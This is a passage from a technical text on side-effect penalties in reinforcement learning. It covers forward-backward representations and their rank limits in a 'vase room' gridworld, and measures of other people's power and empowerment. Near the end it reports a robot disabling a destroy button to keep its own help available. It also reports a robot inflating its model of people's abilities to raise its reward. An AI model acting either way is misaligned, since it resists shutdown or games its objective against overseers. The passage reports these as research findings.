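Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, replace these tables with two networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a vector z, and its output summarizes where the agent will go. The backward network B takes a state and describes it as a destination. Both outputs have length d, and so does z, which works as the label of a policy. The networks should satisfy

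M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′, and π_z is the policy that takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z in every state. Touati and Ollivier let B depend on the action as well, but the goals in the vase room don't need this.

Values follow in four steps:

1. Put the factorization into the formula for Q. The value of policy π_z for reward r becomes F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the training data.
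2. Choose the policy whose label is z_r itself. Its value is F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.
3. By definition, this policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r. It therefore always takes the best action according to its own values.
4. A policy with this property is optimal, so F(s, a, z_r) · z_r is the best achievable value for r.

A side-effect penalty can therefore estimate V(s, g) as the maximum of F(s, a, z_g) · z_g over actions a, without training for goal g.

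### What the training minimizes

The definition is circular, because F predicts the behaviour of a policy that is itself defined by F. Training works on both at once, using the recursion that the successor measure obeys. The time spent in s′ is 1 if the agent is there now, plus γ times the time predicted from the next state. This gives the loss

E[ ( F(s, a, z) · B(s′) − γ F̄(s₁, π_z(s₁), z) · B̄(s′) )² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z) · B(s) ]

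where s₁ is the next state, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks that supply the targets. For each update, the learner draws a stored transition from s to s₁, a random z and an unrelated state s′ from the data. The squared term moves the prediction for s′ towards γ times the prediction one step later. The last term raises the prediction for the state the agent was actually in.

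The last term comes from an ordinary regression. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, show that the loss fits F · B to the ratio of the successor measure to ρ. Multiplying out the square leaves a term in which ρ cancels, so training doesn't require knowing ρ. Training also doesn't have to wait for the agent to reach some goal, since the agent is always in some state.

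Another term keeps the entries of B uncorrelated and of unit size. Without it, the learner could double F and halve B without changing their product. The learner can draw any number of vectors z for each transition, because this requires no extra data. Touati and Ollivier draw them from a rescaled normal distribution, but note that a designer who knows something about the likely rewards can instead draw z vectors that match those rewards. For a penalty, that would bring the training goals closer to the goal distribution.

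### From a goal to a vector

If the reward is a formula, the designer computes z_r by averaging r(s)B(s) over stored states. If only examples are available, the designer averages over those instead. For the goal of reaching one known state g, Touati and Ollivier set z = B(g).

This shortcut leaves out a factor of ρ(g), since the exact vector for a reward of 1 in state g is ρ(g)B(g). The omission does not change which action is best, but it divides the value by ρ(g), which distorts a penalty that averages over goals. If one state makes up 20% of the data and another 1%, the shortcut multiplies their values by 5 and by 100, so the rarer state counts twenty times too much relative to the other. The designer has to put ρ(g) back or rescale each goal.

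Vectors for simple goals can be added, so B(g₁) + B(g₂) describes a reward in either of two places. In Touati and Ollivier's tests, the agent given this sum went to the nearer place, and subtracting a multiple of B for forbidden states made it go around them. An ordinary goal-conditioned network can't combine goals this way after training, because the best value for a choice of two places is not the sum of the best values for each. F can represent the policy for the combination because it also takes z as an input.

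Because of that input, F has to run again for every goal, unlike the state stream of a goal-conditioned network. Comparing the current state with the baseline over 1,000 goals therefore takes 2,000 runs of F.

### Scores on unseen rewards

In the 2021 experiments, which included a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman, the method matched networks trained specifically to reach goals. Performance rose steadily with d, and vectors of about 100 numbers were enough for navigation in Ms. Pacman from screen images.

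*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022, revised 2023) makes a broader comparison between the forward-backward representation and ten kinds of successor features, which differ in how the features are learned. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets a new reward after training and has to act on it at once. The 13 tasks involved a maze and three simulated robots that had to walk, run, jump or flip. Every method trained on the same recordings without rewards, then received 10,000 states labelled with the new reward or, in the maze, the goal position. The feature vectors had length 50, or 100 in the maze.

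The baseline was an agent trained separately for each task on the same recordings with the rewards included. The forward-backward agent earned 81% as much reward on average, and 85% on the best set of recordings. The second-best agent, at 74%, used graph Laplacian features, which vary as little as possible between neighbouring states. Other learned features did well on some tasks and badly on others.

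These results are impressive for an agent that has never seen the reward, but later tests show how much they depend on the setup. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, and Zheng and colleagues both ran the forward-backward method on the same three robots while testing their own alternatives. The table shows each robot's average score over four tasks, out of 1,000.

| Robot | Forward-backward, run by Agarwal and colleagues | Their alternative | Forward-backward, run by Zheng and colleagues | Their alternative |
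|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 595 | 689 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 586 | 626 | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 569 | 619 | 246 | 645 |

The same method scored less than half as much in one laboratory as in the other on two of the three robots. Zheng and colleagues found that earlier papers also disagreed, so they reimplemented all the methods from scratch, with shared settings where possible.

The averages also hide large differences between goals. In a fourth environment of Agarwal and colleagues, a moving point had to reach one of four corners. The forward-backward agent scored 898 for the top left and 19 for the bottom right. If the estimated values are as uneven as the scores, losing access to the bottom right would hardly change a penalty averaged over the four corners. Manipulating objects is also hard. When a robot arm had to move a single cube, the forward-backward agent of Zheng and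 colleagues succeeded in 2% of attempts, and the best of the seven methods in 30%.

Like the earlier benchmarks, these tests score actions, not values. A few features can be enough for choosing actions. In an example from Touati and colleagues, an agent on a ring of n cells needs only two, the sine and cosine of its angle, to find the best route to any cell. The eight outer cells of the vase room form such a ring.

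Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 per step in one cell of the ring. The closest fit to this reward with the two features is a smooth bump of height 0.25 centred on that cell. An agent using this fit still acts optimally, taking the shortest path to the cell and staying there. If the agent is moved from that cell to the opposite side of the ring, its true value falls from 10 to 6.56, a loss of 3.44. The value estimated from the two features falls from 2.50 to 1.36, a loss of 1.14, which is about a third of the true loss.

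### Rewards that turn into zero

The bump illustrates how the vector z_r approximates any reward. If the entries of B are uncorrelated and of unit size, z_r gives the weights for the least-squares fit of r by the features in B over the training data. The estimated value is the value of that fit. If r is uncorrelated with every feature in B, the fit and z_r are both zero, so the estimate is zero for every state and action. Touati and Ollivier acknowledged in 2021 that their method treats such rewards as zero.

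In 2026 Zheng and colleagues proved that such rewards exist whenever d is smaller than the number of state-action pairs. The proof compares the ranks of two matrices:

1. Write the successor measure of a policy as a square matrix with one row and one column for each state-action pair. It is the inverse of I − γP, up to a constant, where P contains the policy's transition probabilities.
2. That inverse always exists. Multiplying a list of numbers x by P only averages its entries, so the largest entry of γPx is at most γ times the largest entry of x. Subtracting γPx from x can therefore never give zero unless x is zero.
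3. An invertible matrix has full rank, so the successor measure has as many independent columns as there are state-action pairs.
4. The product of F and B has rank at most d. It can match the successor measure exactly only if d is at least the number of state-action pairs.
5. If d is smaller, B has fewer rows than columns. Some non-zero reward then gives z = 0, and the estimate for it is zero everywhere.

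The true optimal values for that reward cannot all be zero. The reward in any state equals the value there minus the discounted value of what follows, so if all the values were zero, the reward would be zero everywhere.

Multiplying the reward by a thousand multiplies the true values by a thousand, while the estimate stays at zero. Zheng and colleagues therefore correctly state that the error can be arbitrarily large, but this is only because the reward can be scaled without limit. Any estimator that is 1% wrong about some reward also has an arbitrarily large error if rewards can be arbitrarily large. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ) in magnitude, so neither can the error for a vanishing reward. This bound applies to a side-effect penalty, which has to put its goals on a common scale anyway.

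The remaining error is still serious for a side-effect penalty. For a vanishing reward, the relative error is 100%, and more training with the same d does not reduce it. The goal contributes nothing to the average, whatever the agent does to the world. In the vase room, an exact representation needs 85 features if rewards may depend on actions, and 17 if they depend only on states.

How much of an ordinary goal the features lose depends on the goal. The room with 100 cells and five vases has about 3,200 states. Suppose the feature vectors have length 128, the training data cover all states equally, and a reward function gives each state an independent random number with mean zero. The best fit then keeps on average 128/3,200, or 4%, of the reward's squared size. Most gridworld tests of attainable utility preservation used random rewards like these as auxiliary goals, except that their average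 was positive. The features can keep much more of a goal that changes smoothly from state to state.

### A remedy for a different problem

Zheng and colleagues also studied whether training converges. The usual proof for this kind of learning requires every update to shrink the distance between any two estimates by the factor γ. They show that forward-backward updates lack this property because the policy changes along with the predictions. In a test world with three states, where the exact answer is known, the method had not reached that answer after 100,000 training steps.

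Their remedy, one-step forward-backward learning, removes this circular dependency. The forward network predicts the future under the policy that produced the recordings, so it no longer needs z as an input. Given a reward, the agent computes z as before and takes the action with the highest predicted value. In the three-state world, the errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. Across ten benchmark domains, the one-step scores averaged 1.4 times those of the original method. The original method did better in two of the ten, and ratios above 2 in two others raised the average considerably.

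The remedy still gives z = 0 for some rewards, because B still has length d. Like the contrastive methods, the remedy also estimates what the recorded policy would achieve, with at most one improved action at the start.

If the recordings of the vase room come from an agent that picks among its five actions at random and stays where it is when it walks into a wall, the agent will eventually hit the vase. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step while the vase is whole, the recorded policy has a value of 4.98 from the start, or 6.46 if the agent chooses the best first move and then acts at random. The best policy has a value of 10. Breaking the vase reduces all three values to zero, so the one-step method would detect the damage but estimate the loss at 6.46 at most.

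### What short vectors blur

We can't expect an exact representation in a large world, so the practical question is how good an approximation of length d can be. Touati and colleagues argue that short vectors can approximate successor measures well, because after many steps the starting point matters little and the predictions for different starts become similar.

Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025), in *Shift Before You Learn*, dispute this because the successor measure also includes the first few steps. At step 0 the agent is still in its starting state, so a table of starting states against current states has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, which makes it as hard to compress as any table can be.

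The vase room shows the effect. Under a fixed policy, we can split the differences between states into patterns that each shrink by a constant factor λ at every step. A pattern's weight in the successor measure is 1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …, or 1/(1 − γλ). Dropping the first k steps multiplies this weight by λ^k. The 17 patterns for the agent that moves at random are as follows.

| Pattern | Number of patterns | λ | Weight, all steps | Weight without the first five steps |
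|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all states | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Vase whole or broken | 1 | 0.91 | 5.59 | 3.53 |
| Which side of the room | 4 | 0.8 | 3.57 | 1.17 |
| Finer position | 2 | 0.6 | 2.17 | 0.17 |
| Finest position | 9 | 0.4 or less | 0.85 to 1.56 | under 0.02 |

With all steps included, the weights decline slowly and never come near zero, so truncating the list of patterns at any point loses some information. Without the first five steps, six patterns hold almost all the weight. The weights are only a rough guide to the errors, because breaking the vase is irreversible and the exact theory for rooms with irreversible changes is more complicated.

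Dubail and colleagues prove that a large enough shift makes a low-rank approximation accurate for every entry of the table. They expect the necessary shift to be small in practice, depending on how quickly the agent's starting position within a region, such as one room of a house, stops affecting where it is later. They also tested shifted successor measures of limited rank in a maze, and the agent reached its goals most often when the measure left out the first few steps.

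Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction*, reach a similar result by making time coarser. Their agent repeats each action k times, which reduces the fine patterns exponentially in k. In discrete and continuous four-room worlds, the effective rank of the successor measure fell as k rose, and the agents learned better. Larger networks did not reliably help, and sometimes did worse because they were fitting details that are hard to predict. Raising the discount factor also lowers the effective rank, but it makes training less stable.

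Either method loses short-range detail. In Touati and Ollivier's 2021 maze experiment, the value estimates with d = 25 were blurred around the goal, and the agent often stopped right next to it. The blurring was much weaker with d = 75.

Some of this loss of information helps a side-effect penalty, because the small penalty that the exact calculation gives ordinary steps is unnecessary. Lasting damage is a slow pattern, and the state of the vase ranks second in the table, ahead of all information about the agent's position, so a learned representation of modest length would probably keep it. That ranking may not hold in a larger world. With five vases, the vectors have limited space for both the 32 combinations of broken and intact vases and the layout of the rooms. The training loss also weights states by how often they occur in the data, and a careless explorer seldom records a room with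 every vase intact.

Coarser time steps can also leave out options the agent really has. Suppose the agent in the vase room has to make every move twice. From the left middle cell it can go up to the corner, and from one corner to the next, but it can no longer stop halfway along a wall. To reach the right middle cell it has to go through the vase. Three of the eight intact-vase goals become unreachable from the start, so breaking the vase no longer counts as losing them. The penalty for taking the short route falls from 0.384 to 0.231.

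### The vase room with features for position only

Designers can also leave out part of the world on purpose. In Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier gave the forward network the whole screen but gave the backward network, B, only the player's position. B then covers every function of the position, linear or not, and needs no capacity for anything else. Touati and Ollivier recommend this when the designer knows which part of the state rewards will depend on, and it is a sensible choice for navigation.

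Suppose a designer does the same in the vase room. With nine features, one for each cell, B represents position exactly, and the natural goal distribution gives equal weight to nine goals, one for reaching each cell. The goals no longer depend on the state of the vase. The table shows the number of steps to each cell.

| Goal: reach this cell | From the start | From the centre, vase broken | From the top middle, vase intact |
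|---|---|---|---|
| Left middle | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Top left | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Centre | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top middle | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom middle | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Right middle | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Top right | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 2 | 3 |

After breaking the vase, the agent is farther from three cells and closer to the other six. The truncated difference counts only the losses:

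- Left middle: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1
- Top left: 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09
- Bottom left: 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09

They add up to 0.28, and dividing by nine goals gives a penalty of about 0.031.

From the top middle, with the vase intact, two cells are farther away than they were from the start:

- Left middle: 1 − 0.81 = 0.19
- Bottom left: 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171

The sum is 0.361, which gives a penalty of about 0.040. Walking round the vase now incurs a larger penalty than breaking it. With all 17 states as goals, the penalty for breaking the vase was nearly thirteen times the penalty for walking round it.

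This happens because the centre is close to everything, so standing there is an advantage once the vase no longer counts. Over the whole trip, the undiscounted penalties total 0.090 for the short route and 0.243 for the route along the top. The short route also earns the task reward sooner, so no setting of β can make the agent go round, and raising β makes the short route more attractive.

All nine value estimates in this example are exact, and F receives the full state, including the vase. More training, more data or more goals drawn from the same nine would therefore change nothing.

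The estimates are no better for goals about the vase that the designer adds later. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the vase is whole, and in the data the vase is whole half the time in each outer cell. The best fit to this reward using position alone is 0.5 in every outer cell and 0 in the centre, where the agent can stand only after breaking the vase. The estimated value is 5 at the start. It is 4.5 just after the vase breaks, because the agent can step out of the centre and receive the fitted reward of 0.5 per step again. The estimated loss from breaking the vase is therefore 0.5, when the true loss is 10.

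If B received only the state of the vase, two features would be enough. Breaking the vase would then incur a large penalty, and walking around it would incur none. But the designer would have to know in advance that vases matter.

### Ways round the limit

Longer vectors did better in the 2021 tests, and the method's computation grows only linearly with d. But the findings of Azad and colleagues suggest that increasing d stops helping at some point, because the extra capacity goes to fine patterns that are hard to learn.

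Agarwal and colleagues change the form of the approximation instead. Their starting point is that the time an agent spends in each state-action pair has to obey certain linear equations. The time spent in a state must equal the time that begins there plus the discounted time that flows in from elsewhere. The solutions of linear equations form an affine set, meaning a fixed point plus any weighted sum of fixed directions. The successor measure of every policy can therefore be written as

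M^π(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w^π + b(s, a, s′)

where φ and b are the same for all policies, and only the coordinates w^π depend on the policy. Given a reward, the method searches for the coordinates that maximize the return, subject to the condition that no state gets a negative amount of time.

The calculation now uses the full reward, without first compressing it into one vector for all states, so the reward could vanish only if it cancelled separately for every state and action. The limit is now on which policies the formula can express. With too few coordinates, these may not include the best policy for a goal. An exact version doesn't reduce the number of coordinates much. For a fixed starting point in the vase room, 17 equations constrain 85 numbers, which leaves 68 free coordinates.

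The evidence for this method is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the new form. In small gridworlds, its value maps were sharper than those of the forward-backward method, and it picked fewer wrong actions. On a simulated robot arm, it learned quickly and remained stable, while the forward-backward agent's success rate rose and then fell during training. The largest comparison covers the three robots in the earlier table and the moving point, where its average scores were 7% to 20% higher. For those tests, however, Agarwal and colleagues split φ(s, a, s′) into a product of one part for s and a and another for s′. This restores a two-factor form with features of the future state, so the method again can't represent rewards that those features can't express. Using it for a penalty also requires a separate constrained search for every goal.

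*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2025) keeps the two vectors but changes how a reward becomes z. It uses autoregressive features, so later features depend on the entries of z already computed. In the vase room, the first entry might record whether a goal concerns the vase or the agent's position, and the remaining entries could then describe that goal in more detail. The step from reward to z is no longer linear, so the argument about vanishing rewards doesn't apply in its original form. However, d numbers still cannot distinguish all reward functions when there are more than d states, so some different goals must share a vector.

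A designer can also keep the trained networks and choose the policy by its estimated value instead of by least squares. The estimated value of policy π_z for reward r is F(s, a, z) · z_r for any z, so the agent can try many vectors z and keep the best one, as in generalized policy improvement. The search in the affine method similarly chooses coordinates by the return they give, not by how well some features fit the reward.

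Choosing a better policy helps an agent that only has to act, but it helps less with estimating a penalty. In the position-only room, least squares already finds an ideal policy for keeping the vase whole, because the vase stays whole as long as the agent stays out of the centre. However, the estimated values are 5 before the damage and 4.5 after it, while the true values are 10 and 0. Searching over z cannot correct these estimates, because B has no entry that changes when the vase breaks.

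## Estimating what other people could achieve

The estimators described so far learn how well an agent could pursue each goal with its own abilities. A penalty meant to protect other people requires estimates of how well those people could pursue each goal. People differ from the agent in their bodies, available actions, knowledge and habits, so a goal that is easy for a robot may be impossible for the person who holds it.

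### A shelf only the robot can reach

Suppose the robot in the vase room can also lift the vase onto a high shelf, or take it down again, in one step from any side cell. It can then reach the right middle cell in three steps through the empty centre instead of four round the edge. A person who can't reach the shelf will use the room afterwards, starting from the left middle cell. The table shows the values of the eight goals in which the vase is back in its place.

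| Goal: vase in place, standing in | Before | Robot's value, vase on shelf | Person's value, vase on shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left middle | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each left corner | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Top middle or bottom middle | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Each right corner | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Right middle | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0 |

Using its own values, the robot estimates the average loss over these eight goals at 0.073. The person's average loss is 0.817, the same as if the robot had smashed the vase.

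Differences in knowledge have a similar effect. If the robot puts the vase in one of five identical cupboards, the robot can fetch it in one step, for a value of 0.9. A person who doesn't know which cupboard it is in, and tries them in random order, gets an average value of 0.74.

Successor features don't solve this problem. The features and goal weights can describe what a person wants, but successor features are specific to the policy they were learned from, and some of the robot's policies lift things off high shelves. Generalized policy improvement would pick the best of the robot's stored policies for the person's goal, even if no person could follow it. A learner would need transitions in which people act, but such recordings mostly show what people usually do, not everything they could do.

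### Value functions that belong to other people

The probability distribution over value functions that *Be Considerate* starts from can describe several people, or one person whose aims are uncertain. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, its reward is

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

Here r is its ordinary reward, and the "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much its own task and other people's prospects count. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give three versions of F:

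- **Expected:** the average of V(s′) over the distribution.
- **Worst-case:** the lowest V(s′) among all value functions with a non-zero probability.
- **No-harm:** the average of min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state.

The no-harm version is the truncated penalty with the starting state as the baseline, so it brings back the incentive to interfere. The worst-case version doesn't weight the value functions by how likely they are, so one far-fetched function in the set can determine what the agent does.

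In one test, six agents want to take turns playing with a doll, and the first decides where to leave it. With the expected version, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case version, it minimizes the distance for whoever is farthest away. With the no-harm version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would make things worse for one agent. An agent that considers only its own future value leaves the doll by its own door.

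Four kitchen scenarios compare the same two sources of values more directly. Each entry gives the extra steps for the first agent, then for the next agent, relative to doing the task from the initial state without considering anyone else.

| Values used | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| The first agent's own | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
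| The next agent's | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the first agent has to close the fridge, and its own value estimates are good enough because both agents have the same abilities. In Peanut, the next agent has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps, but the first agent cleans it for someone like itself, which takes one. In Salt, the first agent is tall and may put the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter agent needs an extra step. In Cookies, the first agent preheats the oven for the next one.

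These results show that using the right value function matters, but the experimenters supplied that function. In the kitchen experiment, the first agent knew the next agent's value function for certain. The project left open how to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions and compute with it.

### What a little consideration buys in Craft-World

In Craft-World, a gridworld modelled on Minecraft, two agents each have to make a box and leave. Both need the only key to the factory. In one experiment they act at the same time, so the first agent's reward includes a share α₂ of the second agent's reward as it arrives, instead of a value at the end. Each step costs 1, and the second agent loses 100 if it can't finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report these returns:

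| α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent ignores the second, it leaves with the key. Putting the key back lowers the first agent's return by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second go first, which swaps their returns without improving the total.

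The gain of 90 also depends on how the second agent behaves. The experimenters gave it a fixed policy of waiting for the key at the storage spot near the exit, where the first agent can conveniently leave it. If it had waited at the other storage spot or given up, the same considerate act would have produced a smaller gain.

Too much consideration can also lower the two agents' average return. This happened when the second agent entered only after the first had left, because a large α₂ made the first agent carry extra materials to the factory for the second.

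A simpler variant replaces values with a list of things people might want to do and the states in which they can start doing them. In a mail-room example, five people need a key, but each can enter only some of the rooms. With α₂ = 1, the agent leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the people can enter. With α₂ = 5, it chooses a room open to four, and with α₂ = 25, it walks to the common area, which is open to all five. This variant needs much less information than a value function, but it doesn't measure whether a task people can still start has become slower or less likely to succeed.

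Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) restate the method in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* and suggest giving more weight to people with lower expected returns, or combining a group's value functions by vote. Either way, the designer has to put people's values on a common scale. Otherwise someone whose rewards are in the hundreds counts for more than someone whose rewards are fractions.

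### Measuring a person's power over many goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, calculate other people's values from a model of how people act. A goal is a set of states that someone might want to bring about, and the robot forms no belief about which goal a person actually has. For each person and goal, the calculation has four steps:

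1. Estimate how good each action looks to the person. The person is cautious and expects the worst thing the robot might do, apart from actions it has committed itself not to take.
2. Turn these estimates into behaviour. With some probability the person follows a habit. Otherwise they choose at random but favour better-looking actions, to a degree set by a number β.
3. Calculate the probability V(s, g) that a person who acts like this reaches g, given what the robot will really do.
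4. Combine the results for all the goals into the person's power, W(s) = log₂ Σ over g of V(s, g)^ζ.

With ζ = 1, a choice between two certain outcomes would count the same as a choice between two coin tosses with four possible results in total, since 2 × 1 = 4 × ½. With ζ = 2, the sums are 2 × 1² = 2 and 4 × (½)² = 1, so the certain choice is worth one bit and the choice between coin tosses is worth zero bits.

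*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formula from a list of desirable properties. The function applied to each value has to curve upwards if making reliable goals more reliable at the expense of unlikely ones should count as a gain. It has to be a power of V if delaying every goal equally should never change which situation ranks higher. Together, these two properties require the exponent ζ to be greater than 1. The logarithm comes from requiring power to add up across unrelated situations. When two situations don't interact, the probability of achieving a pair of goals, one from each, is the product of the two probabilities. The sum over all pairs is then the product of the two separate sums, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

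The 2026 version discounts delayed goals, so it applies directly to the vase room. In this example, ζ = 2, γ = 0.9, and the goals are every combination of the person's position and the vase's condition (in place, broken or on the shelf). A person in the left middle cell who always takes the best route has a power of 3.46 bits while the vase is in place. This falls to 2.69 bits whether the robot puts the vase on the shelf or breaks it, because in both cases the person can still choose among nine positions in an open room but can no longer change the vase.

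W is a total, so gains on some goals can offset losses on others. A side-effect penalty should still compare V(s, g) goal by goal before summing.

A separate formula combines the power of different people and strongly protects those with the least. With the recommended setting, no increase in power for someone who already has at least one yes-or-no choice can make up for reducing another person from one such choice to none.

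### How far the calculations have gone

In a small world without loops, the robot can calculate everything exactly by working backwards from the final states. For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham proposed learning in two phases. In the first, the robot learns how each person would act for each goal. In the second, it learns its own policy together with V and the power measure. They expect the first phase to converge but are less sure about the second, because the robot's policy and the values it learns from keep changing in response to each other.

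The method as first described uses a separate learner for each person and goal. For many people and goals, the paper suggests shared networks that take descriptions of the person and the goal as inputs and are trained on samples of both. Such a network is a goal-conditioned value function with the person as an extra input. The exponent ζ reduces the effect of its errors. If the network assigns a value of 0.1 to each of 1,000 goals that are out of reach, these errors add 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to the sum at ζ = 2, compared with 100 at ζ = 1. The remaining 10 is still as much as the person would get from ten goals they could certainly reach.

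The 2025 experiment was far smaller. A robot shared one gridworld with a simulated person behind a locked door that only the robot could open. Every open cell counted as a possible goal, and the learner used tables rather than neural networks. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. The result shows that the measure can lead to helpful behaviour in a very simple case, but it is little evidence of accuracy, since opening the only door improves almost any measure of the person's options. The 2026 paper has no simulations and leaves scalable estimation to a later paper.

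The measure also counts what people can do with the robot's help. In a 2026 example with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually disables the destroy button, because losing the robot's help would permanently reduce the person's power. A penalty should therefore hold the robot's help fixed when comparing people's value estimates between two states, for example by assuming that the robot does nothing further in either state.

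### Measuring influence without any goals

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens later, without reference to any goals. It uses mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the action reveals about the future state.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate a version they call effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour instead of searching for the behaviour with the most influence. For each recorded action, contrastive learning estimates the ratio of a later state's probability after that action to its average probability from the same starting point. The average logarithm of this ratio is the mutual information between the action and the later state. The later state is k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^k,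 as in a successor measure. The robot acts to increase the mutual information over time. The method outperformed earlier ones in a gridworld with obstacles and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

The method needs recordings of the person acting alongside the robot, but no reward function or list of goals. However, it can miss things the person could do but normally doesn't. If someone always takes the same action in a given state, that action carries no information, so their effective empowerment there is zero, however many options they have. For example, if someone makes coffee in exactly the same way every morning, their effective empowerment is zero at each step, so losing the coffee machine may barely change the measure.

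Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward people earn. The proof assumes that people's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states and that every state can be reached. A broken vase violates the second assumption, because no policy can make it whole again. The guarantee therefore does not cover the state with the broken vase, which is one of the two states a side-effect penalty compares.

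In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's empowerment under its current behaviour can be a weak lower bound on its maximum empowerment. Their method uses recordings to learn a fixed number K of skills and a model of which states each skill would lead to. It uses the same recursion as the successor measure, so the recordings can come from any behaviour. The empowerment estimate is high where the skills lead to clearly different futures. It can't exceed log₂ K bits, so K limits how many futures it can distinguish, much as the number of features limits how many goals an estimator can distinguish.

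This method was built to help an agent explore, and it measures the agent's own empowerment. Recordings of a person's actions could in principle give the same estimate for that person. The estimate would also include skills the person has never thought of combining.

Neither version accounts for whether the influence is useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four goals and three time steps. One robot lets the person flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. The person has eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Another robot lets the person reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot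 that maximizes the person's empowerment would offer the switches and leave every goal out of reach.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The rankings by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with goal-based power had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. Every outcome in this test was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and agreement could be much worse in a real house.

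### What happens when the model of the person is wrong

The methods need different information about people, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Source of the values | What it needs to know about people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own values | Nothing | Counts goals that only the robot can reach |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | Their value functions and how likely each is | Protects interests that nobody has, or misses real ones |
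| Heitzig and Potham | Their possible goals and how they act for each | Misjudges what they could manage |
| Myers and colleagues | Recordings of their behaviour with the robot | Misses unused options and counts useless influence |
| Garg and colleagues, if applied to people | Recordings of their actions | Counts options they would never find |

A model that overestimates people's abilities can make a penalty too small in some cases and too large in others, so rescaling the penalty can't fix both errors. Suppose a person fails to reach a goal if they slip once on the way, and the model uses a slip rate of 1% per step when the true rate is 10%. If the robot moves their medicine from one step away to 20 steps away, the estimated loss in their chance of reaching it is 0.99 − 0.82 = 0.17, but the true loss is 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78. If the medicine was already 20 steps away and the robot destroys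 it, the estimated loss is 0.82, but the true loss is only 0.12.

The power measure has a similar problem when the robot decides how many options to offer. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 analysis, the robot chooses the number of buttons, k, each of which fulfils a different goal. A person who wants one particular goal presses the right button with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). With ζ = 2, the robot maximizes k times the square of this probability, and the best k is about e^β − 1. If the robot assumes β is 3, it offers 19 buttons and expects the person to press the right one 53% of the time. If β is really 1, the person succeeds only 13% of the time, compared with 73% if there were two buttons.

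Replacing the person with a general-purpose predictor doesn't avoid such mistakes. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests text. Calculating it exactly requires the probability of everything the person might write next, which nobody knows, so the paper uses a pre-trained language model in place of the person. The assistant learns to write the parts that this model can easily predict, on the reasoning that the person would have little influence by writing them. But if the person would have written something unusual where the model predicts a standard passage, the assistant takes over a decision that mattered to them.

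Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce a convenient but false model of people, which they call wishful thinking. This would be especially likely if the robot's reward could influence the model, because the robot could then raise its estimate of people's power by overestimating their abilities instead of helping them. Training the model separately, on data that the robot's reward can't affect, would remove that incentive, but the model could still be wrong about people whose behaviour the data doesn't cover.

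## Choosing a goal distribution the estimator can handle

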